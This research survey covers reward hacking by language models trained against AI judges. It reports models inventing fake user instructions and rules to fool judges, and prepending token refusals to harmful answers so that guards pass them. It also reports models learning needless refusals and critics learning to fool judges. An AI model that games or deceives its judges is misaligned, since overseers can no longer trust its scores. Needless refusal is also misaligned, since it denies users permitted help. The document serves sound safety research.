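With low reasoning effort, the distilled judge wrote an average of 43 tokens before its score, compared with 200 for medium and 982 for high. Models trained on the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner and hacked it more severely. The Meta and Yale researchers conclude that distillation and long reasoning are both important for training strong models.

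That conclusion depends on a reference judge that the strongest models had learned to deceive. Distillation may give a small judge its teacher's sound judgment, or it may pass on the teacher's weaknesses, so that the same responses fool both. Either would raise the scores from gpt-oss-120b. The inspected responses point to the second explanation, at least for the late rise, because a model that declines to write a harmless essay has not become better at following instructions. Separating the two explanations would require human ratings of the models from each row of the table.

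### Inventing the user's instructions

The researchers also trained judges to pick the better of two responses. In this version, the trained model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and each response $y_i$ earns the share of the others that it beats:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[J(y_i, y_j) = y_i\right]$$

Here $J$ is the judge's choice, and the bracket is 1 if the judge chose $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The judge has to compare every response with every other, so training took about six times as long, and the researchers ran only a small experiment.

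The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8 percent of pairs when it reasoned and 90.0 percent when it didn't. As before, the model trained with the non-reasoning judge saw its scores collapse when gpt-oss-120b graded it, while the model trained with the reasoning judge did very well. This time the Llama model also did well on both parts of Arena-Hard, scoring 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8 percent.

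In the published example, the model wrote the short program that the user wanted, then added a false copy of the user's request containing detailed demands about headings and wording that its own response met. The baseline model's answer naturally didn't meet them. The response also contained many claims that it was correct and dozens of lines stating that the text had ended.

Arena-Hard's prompt for these harder questions tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, which should make it harder to mislead. But GPT-4.1 could already see both responses, and its "own" answer copied the trained model's program, including the invented headings. It then marked the baseline down for leaving them out. The trained model's false requirements made the other answer look worse, whereas the earlier model had used a false rule to excuse its own answer.

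### Defences tried since March 2026

None of the later experiments repeats the one at Meta and Yale. Although several teams have tried defences against reward hacking in general, nobody has tested a defence against invented rules in training.

Zhou's best defence was to have the judge commit to its own answer first and accept the response only if the two answers matched. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, even though it could still see the response. When it was only told to solve the problem and compare results, it still accepted 71.9 percent. Arena-Hard's instruction to GPT-4.1 looks more like this weaker version.

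A judge of essays has no single answer to commit to, but it could read the request and the real rules first and record whether the request should be refused. With the essay about habits, it would have recorded "no" before seeing any invented rule. This would help less when the verdict depends on details of the response, as it does with Mia's four laptop settings.

Another defence is to train a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had one Gemini model play two roles on difficult maths problems. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model read both and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

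Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy declined after peaking at 72.6 percent. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for many more steps, while the judge remained about as reliable as before. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. A critic could presumably point out that a rule appears nowhere in the judge's instructions, which gpt-oss-120b failed to do. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its objections grew longer and it won nearly every time, so the critic had also learned to fool the judge. A critic under the same pressure might also start to invent rules.

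A strong judge with specific questions seems to hold up better than one asked for an overall score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, with a separate checklist for every question, to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, the Scale AI researchers counted how many of the checklist items the model had newly satisfied were ones that three frontier judges unanimously rejected.

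With gpt-oss-120b, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medicine and between 19 and 28 percent on science. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39 to 65 percent on medicine and from 63 to 75 percent on science. An invented rule would do little to satisfy a checklist item such as whether an answer names a particular side effect. The checklists had their own weakness, though. Judges that didn't use them preferred the model as it was before training, because training had made its answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

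### Needless refusals without persuasion

A model can also learn needless refusals from a judge that nobody has deceived. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions, with half a point for saying "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave during training about the capitals of former states. On new questions about such capitals, the trained model refused to answer 98 percent of those it had known before, including the one about the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94 percent of the refused questions correctly.

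A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges had the same doubts. The usual measures, accuracy and the overall refusal rate, didn't reveal the loss. In law, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a trained model that switched to long non-answers full of citations, which could pass for advice. A rising refusal rate therefore isn't enough to show that a model is inventing rules, and someone has to read the responses.

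### Whether an invented rule could excuse harm

The judges at Meta graded overall quality and had no written safety rules. The response gpt-oss-120b accepted was useless to the user but did not help anyone cause harm, so accepting it wasn't a miss. The experiment is relevant to safety because a reasoning judge accepted the response's claim about which rules applied, even though it had instructions to look out for manipulation. A judge that accepts a false rule against answering might also accept a false rule that permits it. For example, the homework assistant could give Mia's four settings and cite a made-up rule that lets drama pupils study the web filter.

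This may be harder with a safety judge, which has the real rules in its prompt and can look for the one that the response cites, although Gemma had the text of a rule and still inferred a limit that wasn't in it. A safety judge would also have to accept a response containing four working harmful instructions, while gpt-oss-120b only had to accept a refusal in place of an essay.

The incentives also differ. A safety judge gives full marks for a plain refusal of a harmful request, so a model has no reason to look for an argument that answering is allowed. If the reward also includes a score for helpfulness, as it did in Mu and colleagues' method, a harmful answer with a convincing excuse could earn more than a refusal. The model would still have to write such an answer by chance before training could reinforce it, and its earlier safety training makes that less likely.

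Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the Meta and Yale experiment with harmful requests, a reward for helpfulness and a reasoning judge given written safety rules. People, not just a second judge, would need to check the results, because Lee and colleagues found that safety judges share a blind spot.

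## What happens to harmful answers when a model is trained against a safety judge

The judges in the Meta and Yale experiment scored general quality. Lee and colleagues instead used safety verdicts as the reward and measured what happened to the harmful answers the judge missed. Their main judge, Jev, returns a probability without reasoning, so their results can't show whether a model learns to argue with a reasoning judge. But they do show whether harmful answers disappear during training or become concentrated in the cases the judge gets wrong.

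In some runs, GPT-4o mini replaced Jev as the judge that supplied the reward for harmful requests, answering only yes or no. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b (at low reasoning effort) served as reference judges. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a sample of responses, also without written reasoning.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. About 40 percent of the prompts were harmful requests, and a response to one of these received a reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is Jev's probability that the response was harmful. On other prompts, a response lost reward if it looked like a refusal. They ran each main set-up twice with different random seeds.

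### The share and the amount of missed harm

A confident miss is a harmful response that the judge accepts with high confidence. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest level at which at least 95 percent of Jev's confident verdicts on 100 calibration cases were correct. A harmful response is therefore a confident miss if Jev assigns it a probability of harm below 7 percent, and it would then not be sent to a stronger judge.

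Confident misses can make up a growing share of the remaining harm even while they become rarer. Lee and colleagues therefore measured both the share and the amount:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses to harmful requests}}}_{\text{amount}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}}}_{\text{share}} \times \frac{\text{harmful responses}}{\text{all responses to harmful requests}}$$

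Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to harmful requests early in training. 100 of them are harmful, and the judge confidently passes 10 of those, which is 10 percent of the harmful responses and 1 percent of all responses. If only 30 in 1,000 are harmful by the end of training and the judge confidently passes 6, the share of harmful responses it passes has doubled to 20 percent, but they now make up only 0.6 percent of all responses. Training reduced both the harmful responses that the judge catches and those it passes, but the ones it catches fell faster.

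Now suppose 40 responses are harmful at the end and the judge confidently passes 20. Total harm has still fallen by more than half, but confident misses have doubled. A developer would call both runs a success if they tracked only total harm, or a failure if they tracked only the share of harmful responses that the judge confidently passed.

### Probability rewards and yes/no rewards

When Jev's probability was the reward, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs according to Qwen3Guard's labels, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. According to gpt-oss-120b, it fell in 10. But the share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons, in which Lee and colleagues assessed each run under four definitions of harm based on one or both reference judges.

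They also trained Llama on a yes/no version of the same judge, which gave a reward of 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This time the amount rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The table compares Llama's first 50 training steps with the second half of its training, in percent, using Qwen3Guard's labels.

| Reward | Responses that were harmful | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
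|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, second run | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Yes/no, first run | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Yes/no, second run | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained on yes/no rewards fulfilled about 16 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, down from 28.7 percent before training.

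In the usual form of GRPO, a response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If all eight rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Yes/no rewards make this common, because a judge that passes all eight responses gives each of them a 1. On Llama, 92 percent of the groups for harmful requests had no signal under the yes/no reward, compared with 70 to 75 percent under the probability reward. When the yes/no rewards did differ, they differed by the largest possible amount. Early in training, the standard deviation within such groups was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for probabilities.

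Lee and colleagues therefore describe the yes/no signal as rare but oversized. Its rarity probably matters more than its size, because they also normalised rewards within each group. If they did this by dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, most of the difference in size would have cancelled out.

Suppose Jev gives seven refusals a 1 percent probability of harm. The eighth response is a confident miss, a harmful answer to which Jev gives 6 percent. A yes/no reward gives all eight a 1, so nothing discourages the harmful answer. The probability reward gives the refusals 0.99 and the harmful answer 0.94. After division by the group's small standard deviation, the harmful answer ends up about 2.5 standard deviations below average, the same penalty a yes/no reward would give it if it were the only response judged "unsafe". A probability reward can therefore discourage a harmful answer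 that the judge passes, provided the judge rates it as slightly riskier than a refusal. This would explain the results, though Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

The evidence against yes/no rewards has limits. Lee and colleagues tried Jev's yes/no version only on Llama. When GPT-4o mini gave yes/no rewards, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of the changes was significant. The rise under Jev's yes/no reward was concentrated in medical and mental-health requests, where it reached 5.2 and 6.7 points. On other requests it was about 1 point and not significant. But as measured by gpt-oss-120b, the change on the health requests was not significant, and Lee and colleagues divided the requests by topic only after the experiment.

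### Graded rewards from a judge that reasons

The obvious advice, to use the judge's probability as the reward, is harder to follow with a reasoning judge. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that when their judging model reasoned first, the reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. They limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent because the trained models otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. When the judge did not reason, its unrounded probabilities worked much better than 0s and 1s. Chegini and colleagues later saw the same extreme scores in reasoning guards, so a reasoning judge's probability may work much like a yes/no reward.

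One way to avoid this is to have the judge compare responses. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a judge that compares every pair of responses to a task and picks the safer one or declares a tie, so two acceptable responses can still earn different rewards. For a group of eight responses, this takes 28 comparisons instead of eight verdicts.

A judge can also grade how bad a response is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI used penalties that grow with the severity of an unsafe answer. Latif and colleagues turned their judge's 1-to-5 grades into a reward, giving the answer three quarters of the weight and the model's reasoning one quarter. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both gave these grades and measured the results, so any harm it overlooked in training would have gone unnoticed in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues tested only the two extreme grades,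 so it isn't known whether five levels would prevent the rise they saw with two.

### Answers that refuse and then comply

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on probabilities from WildGuard, the open guard. With gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, the rate of confidently passed harmful responses rose from 0.95 to 2.01 percent in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18 to 1.54 percent in the other, which was not significant. With Qwen3Guard as the reference judge, the rate hardly changed in either run.

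Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Experimenters had added token refusals like these to harmful answers by hand, but here the model learned to produce them during training. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training as unsafe, so a developer who used it as the only reference judge would have missed the change. Compared with the untrained model, the trained models fulfilled far fewer HarmBench requests but scored worse on StrongREJECT.

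In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) put an apology and refusal before harmful responses, and WildGuard's verdict changed to "unharmful" on 37.7 percent of them. Three unrelated or neutral sentences together did this for only 0.7 percent. WildGuard's training data may be the cause. Feng and colleagues counted 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in that data, all labelled "unharmful". Such examples don't teach a guard that a response can contain a refusal and still be harmful.

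Reasoning didn't remove the weakness. At least one of three refusal sentences flipped the verdict of the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, on 16.0 percent of harmful responses, compared with 5.7 percent for the neutral sentences. Fewer than 1 percent of the refusals in GuardReasoner's training data were labeled "harmful". Another reasoning guard, whose training data included more varied safe responses, flipped on only 4.9 percent, close to its rate for neutral sentences. A model trained against a reasoning judge that had learned from data like GuardReasoner's might therefore learn to open with an apology instead of an argument.

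Feng and colleagues suppressed a small number of components inside seven guards, which reduced the average flip rate from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. They did not train a model against the repaired guards.

### Mistakes that judges share

Added claims rarely changed Jev's verdicts. Lee and colleagues appended an opinion, a claim of authority or an assurance of safety to harmful responses, and at most 1.7 percent of Jev's "harmful" verdicts flipped, including none of its confident ones. Jev's question includes an instruction to judge the content and not any claims the response makes about its own safety, which may have helped. *RM-OPD* (2026) gives a reward model a similar instruction and also tells it that refusing a harmless request is a real failure.

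Jev's confident misses must therefore have other causes, and other judges make many of the same ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed before training, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three of the 30. The next version of Jev did little better, with 29 confident misses on the same set.

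Reasoning judges share errors with Jev on other tasks too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares Jev with three language models that reason before grading essays, chatbot replies and other work. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors. The criteria concerned quality, and some were matters of taste, so the overlap on safety could be smaller.

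In a direct safety check by Lee and colleagues, two people labelled 200 responses from late in two Llama runs. Ten were confident misses according to the final labels. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only the one that gpt-oss-120b flagged. The two frontier models gave verdicts without written reasoning, so the check can't show whether reasoning would have helped them.

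### How harmful the confident misses were

The two annotators often disagreed about which responses were harmful. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, only a little better than chance, and none of the 10 confident misses was labeled harmful by both. Where they disagreed, the final label usually followed one designated annotator, so using the other's labels would have produced a largely different set. In the other nine cases, the frontier judges may have missed real harm, or their verdicts may have matched those of the annotator who found none.

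The reference judges also greatly overestimated the amount of missed harm. Of the 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, 8 were harmful according to the final human labels. Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe, 2 were harmful. Qwen3Guard's count was about seven to nine times too high. It was still three times too high when a response counted as harmful if either human labeler had marked it that way.

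If Qwen3Guard overestimates harm by the same factor throughout training, a fall in its count still means a fall in harm, but a rise of 1.5 points would be a real rise of about 0.2 points. Human labels matter most for the increases under the yes/no reward and under WildGuard, but nobody has checked those increases, because people labelled only responses from runs that used Jev's probability.

### Recommended checks and their cost

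Lee and colleagues recommend four stages of checks. Before training, the developer chooses the judge's question and confidence threshold and leaves them fixed. The developer next tests the judge on responses that people have labelled. During training, the developer uses two reference judges to track the share and amount of harm that the judge confidently passes. Finally, people label a sample of the responses the judge passed.

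The early checks are cheap enough for a developer to repeat whenever the judge changes. Rescoring all 4,324 labelled items with the new version of Jev cost 14 cents. Raising the confidence threshold also helps, but it costs more. At a threshold of 0.99, Jev confidently missed 1.9 percent of harmful responses instead of 11.2 percent, but 63 percent of all responses had to go to a stronger judge.

Lee and colleagues also advise testing the model at several points in training. One Llama run with GPT-4o mini as the judge fulfilled 73.0 percent of HarmBench requests at step 100, far more than before training, and only 7.7 percent at step 300. A developer who tested only the final model would have missed the high rate at step 100.

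Safety rewards can make a model less useful. The table shows results at the end of training, in percent. Where there were two runs, it shows both. "Harmless requests refused" is measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of acceptable requests that look risky. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained model's answers over the untrained model's on ordinary requests.

| Model and reward | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Answers preferred |
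|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Llama, probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Llama, probability, uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

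Adding a score for helpfulness on harmless prompts made the answers much better, but it did not reliably reduce needless refusals. In one run, Qwen still refused 70.2 percent of acceptable requests. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini during training made Llama refuse more without clearly making it safer. This was probably partly because GPT-4o mini flagged 58.1 percent of the harmless responses among the uncertain cases that people had labelled. Lee and colleagues recommend reserving language-model judges for monitoring and list refusals of borderline requests as an unsolved problem.

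The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a model rewarded only for safety may learn to refuse everything, and therefore adds helpfulness to the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that strongly favoured refusal. The smallest model exploited the reward in 42.6 percent of its responses to clear-cut requests and 48.1 percent of its responses to ambiguous ones.

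### Training against a reasoning safety judge

Targeted searches of work published up to early December 2026 found no experiment in which a reasoning safety judge supplied the reward and the trained model learned to argue for harmful content, though several experiments come close.

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from a preference model, so the trained model could exploit only what the preference model had learned from the reasoning judge. Estimated harmfulness fell as training went on, but too much training made the responses harsh or filled them with stock reassurance, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

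OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment does not mention reward hacking. The Meta and Yale paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), cites deliberative alignment as a successful use of reasoning judges. SARA, a method from Zhou and colleagues at Wayne State, also took part of its reward from a reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. However, its reward discourages models from explaining away a danger they have noted, and a test for reward hacking would need to allow that behavior.

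In other experiments, models argued for harm without a safety judge to persuade. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, the reward favoured harmful answers from the start. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did something similar with gpt-oss-20b in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained some copies to follow a short constitution with a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised them for answering the same requests stated plainly.

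The constitution slowed this training but didn't prevent it. By the end, the copies trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to the disguised requests nearly as often as the original model did after the same training. Their reasoning also contained more excuses, with arguments that the rules did not apply in 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One excuse was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". As in Howe and Carroll's experiments, the excuses appeared even though the reward depended on the answers.

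A judge can also reward unsupported claims on tasks unrelated to safety. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the grading criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge sometimes gave these responses high scores. The researchers then regraded them with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. A safety judge could similarly be required to quote the part of the response or the rules that makes an exception apply.

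Lee and colleagues' results are only weak evidence about what a reasoning judge would do. Jev's question excludes claims of safety, and Jev produces no reasoning that a response could steer. Lee and colleagues also stopped training at 300 steps, while at Meta the sharp rise that came with invented rules began only after 700 to 1,000. Using GRPO may also have limited how much the model exploited the judge. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO exploited a reward designed to be easy to exploit in 48 to 53 percent of responses, compared with 67 to 68 percent for RLOO, another reinforcement learning method.

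Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this. The falling amounts under Jev's probability don't contradict this, because 300 steps may have been too few for the model to find the flaws.

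## Predicting which of a judge's mistakes a trained model will exploit

A developer who tests a judge before training may find many mistakes, but a model often exploits only one or two of them. Three researchers at Columbia University found a way to predict which one comes first. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so *Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplies the two rates:

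$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the model's responses that show a given pattern before training. FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Exposure is therefore the average number of rewards the pattern would receive per step at the start of training.

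Suppose a model writes 256 responses per step. Pattern A appears in 5 percent of them and the judge accepts it 20 percent of the time, so it is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. Pattern B appears in only 0.5 percent, but the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, so it is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. A is rewarded about twice as often as B, even though B fools the judge far more reliably.

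### Worthless answers to maths problems

The seven Columbia judges compared a model's answers to maths problems with reference answers, so they assessed correctness, not safety. The researchers studied 14 patterns that contain no solution, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. One judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, while another accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent.

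The trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges.

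They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and was the most frequent in only 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

The false-positive rate was still informative. With the four main judges, a pattern the model exploited had a higher false-positive rate than one it ignored in 93.7 percent of comparisons, and a higher exposure in 97.4 percent. The researchers had also deliberately varied the frequencies more than tenfold, which gave frequency more influence than it might have in ordinary training.

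Six further runs each had only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. The table shows one run for each pair of patterns.

| Planted pattern | Share of responses (%) | Accepted by the judge (%) | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.1 | 61 | 3.3 | 60 |
| "Correct", with an empty promise of proof | 0.6 | 90 | 1.4 | Never |
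| "{" | 2.5 | 69 | 4.3 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7 | 86 | 1.5 | 50 |
| "Correct", with an empty promise of proof | 1.4 | 90 | 3.2 | 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9 | 30 | 1.4 | Never |

In all six runs, the model exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first, and each time it began doing so within the range of steps the researchers had predicted.

They also repeated four of the main runs with an automatic rule blocking one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern the model exploited in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had originally exploited, and it began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting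 the first. Fixing a judge's most obvious mistake may therefore have no effect, and fixing the one the model is exploiting may delay further exploitation only briefly.

### What one accepted answer is worth

The model exploited patterns only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. It exploited none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even though the judges accepted the patterns just as often on these. The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain the difference.

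Take a group of eight responses to a hard problem, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. If the judge accepts one answer, the average reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.33$. The accepted answer's advantage is $(1 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx +2.65$, and each of the others gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx -0.38$. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formulas for a group in which the judge accepts a share $q$:

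$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

The Columbia researchers used the sample standard deviation, which gives +2.47 instead of +2.65. This shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Standard deviation |
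|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |

On a hard problem, honest attempts mostly fail, so a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to get a reward, whereas on an easy problem several correct answers are rewarded too. Early in training, the judges that the model could exploit accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. Each accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. It would still be about twice as large without the division by the standard deviation, which some versions of GRPO leave out.

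The last column of the table shows a limit to this effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its yes/no rewards, so an evenly split group changes the model most. But the four accepted answers in an even split share the reinforcement, while a lone accepted answer gets all of its group's.

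### Beating the group's average

Exposure measures how many rewards a pattern earns, but GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. In the invented example, if the judge accepts 25 percent of all answers, pattern A's acceptance rate of 20 percent is below average. Training would then discourage A on average, even though A earns twice as many rewards as B.

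The Columbia researchers corrected for this with a second score, where $q_0$ is the share of all the model's answers that the judge accepts before training:

$$\frac{\hat{p}\,(\text{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

By this score, A ranks above B only if the judge accepts fewer than about 12 percent of all answers. The correction explains the one failed prediction among the blocked runs. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 percent of the time but accepted 26 percent of answers overall, so the pattern gave the model almost no advantage. The corrected score separated exploited patterns from ignored ones slightly better than exposure did.

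The same comparison explains why a less exposed pattern can take over later. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the model began to exploit the second pattern 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first, and the second had replaced the first by the end of the run. Early in training, a pattern is compared mainly with failed attempts at the problem. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's rate, and only a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts more often can become more common. The model must also still produce that pattern occasionally. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the first exploit remained.

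### When the starting frequency misleads

Other experiments confirm that the judge's overall error rate is a poor predictor, but they also show that a pattern's starting frequency can be misleading. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

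Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-word phrases. Rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers became more common, because training reinforced them along with the correct working, while those that tended to appear in wrong answers faded away. Measuring exposure before training would not reveal this difference.

The delay that Wang and colleagues saw with self-praise fits the same pattern. Across the eight biases they planted, models exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature often appeared in good answers. The models never exploited two of the biases: a preference for blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and a preference for a particular format in medical answers. Both features were probably too rare in those tasks.

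Good answers to harmless requests often include stories or lessons, so training on those requests could make fictional and educational framings more frequent before any harmful answer benefits from using them as excuses.

The starting frequency of an exploit is also a poor guide to when it will take over if the models or training settings differ. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. Some models cheated more often than others before training but took longer to start cheating in most of their answers. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all affected the timing. Cheating tended to take over sooner when the easy problems came first, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few honest answers could compete with cheating ones. Using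 a simulator to choose the order nearly doubled the number of training steps before cheating took over.

These results don't contradict the Columbia finding, which is about the pattern one model exploits first when there are several. But they suggest that the Columbia formula for timing won't apply to a different training set-up without new measurements.

### Better judges and shallower exploitation

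Exposure doesn't show how far exploitation will go. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang measured its depth as the share of wrong answers that a judge would originally have rejected but accepts late in training:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{late}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{start}}}{1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{start}}}$$

The largest Qwen judge, for example, accepted 16 percent of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 47 percent late in training, so the depth was about 37 percent. Across the 12 pairings of model and judge, depth fell as judge accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.69). The table covers the seven pairings that shared the most common set-up, a model with half a billion parameters that solved 33 percent of new problems before training.

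| Judge | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one at the start (%) | Depth of exploitation (%) | Problems the model solved after 150 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 74 | 98 | 9 |
| OLMo, 1B | 76 | 99 | 2 |
| Llama, 3B | 76 | 83 | 11 |
| OLMo, 7B | 83 | 85 | 21 |
| Llama, 8B | 84 | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen, 3B | 84 | 82 | 25 |
| Qwen, 7B | 89 | 37 | 33 |

Even the best judge only kept the model from getting worse. Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely.

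Wang compared two pairings of model and judge, and exploitation began sooner and went about 40 percentage points deeper in the one where the judge's ability exceeded the model's by more. That pairing was a 0.5B model with the 3B Qwen judge, and the other was a 1.5B model with the 7B Qwen judge. This contradicts the theory Wang was testing, that a larger gap makes exploitation slower and shallower.

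That counts against the theory, but not conclusively. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between the gap and depth was −0.30, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.80 to 0.34. Wang also couldn't separate the effect of the gap from that of judge accuracy. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The study therefore didn't test the case that worries developers most, a judge clearly weaker than the model.

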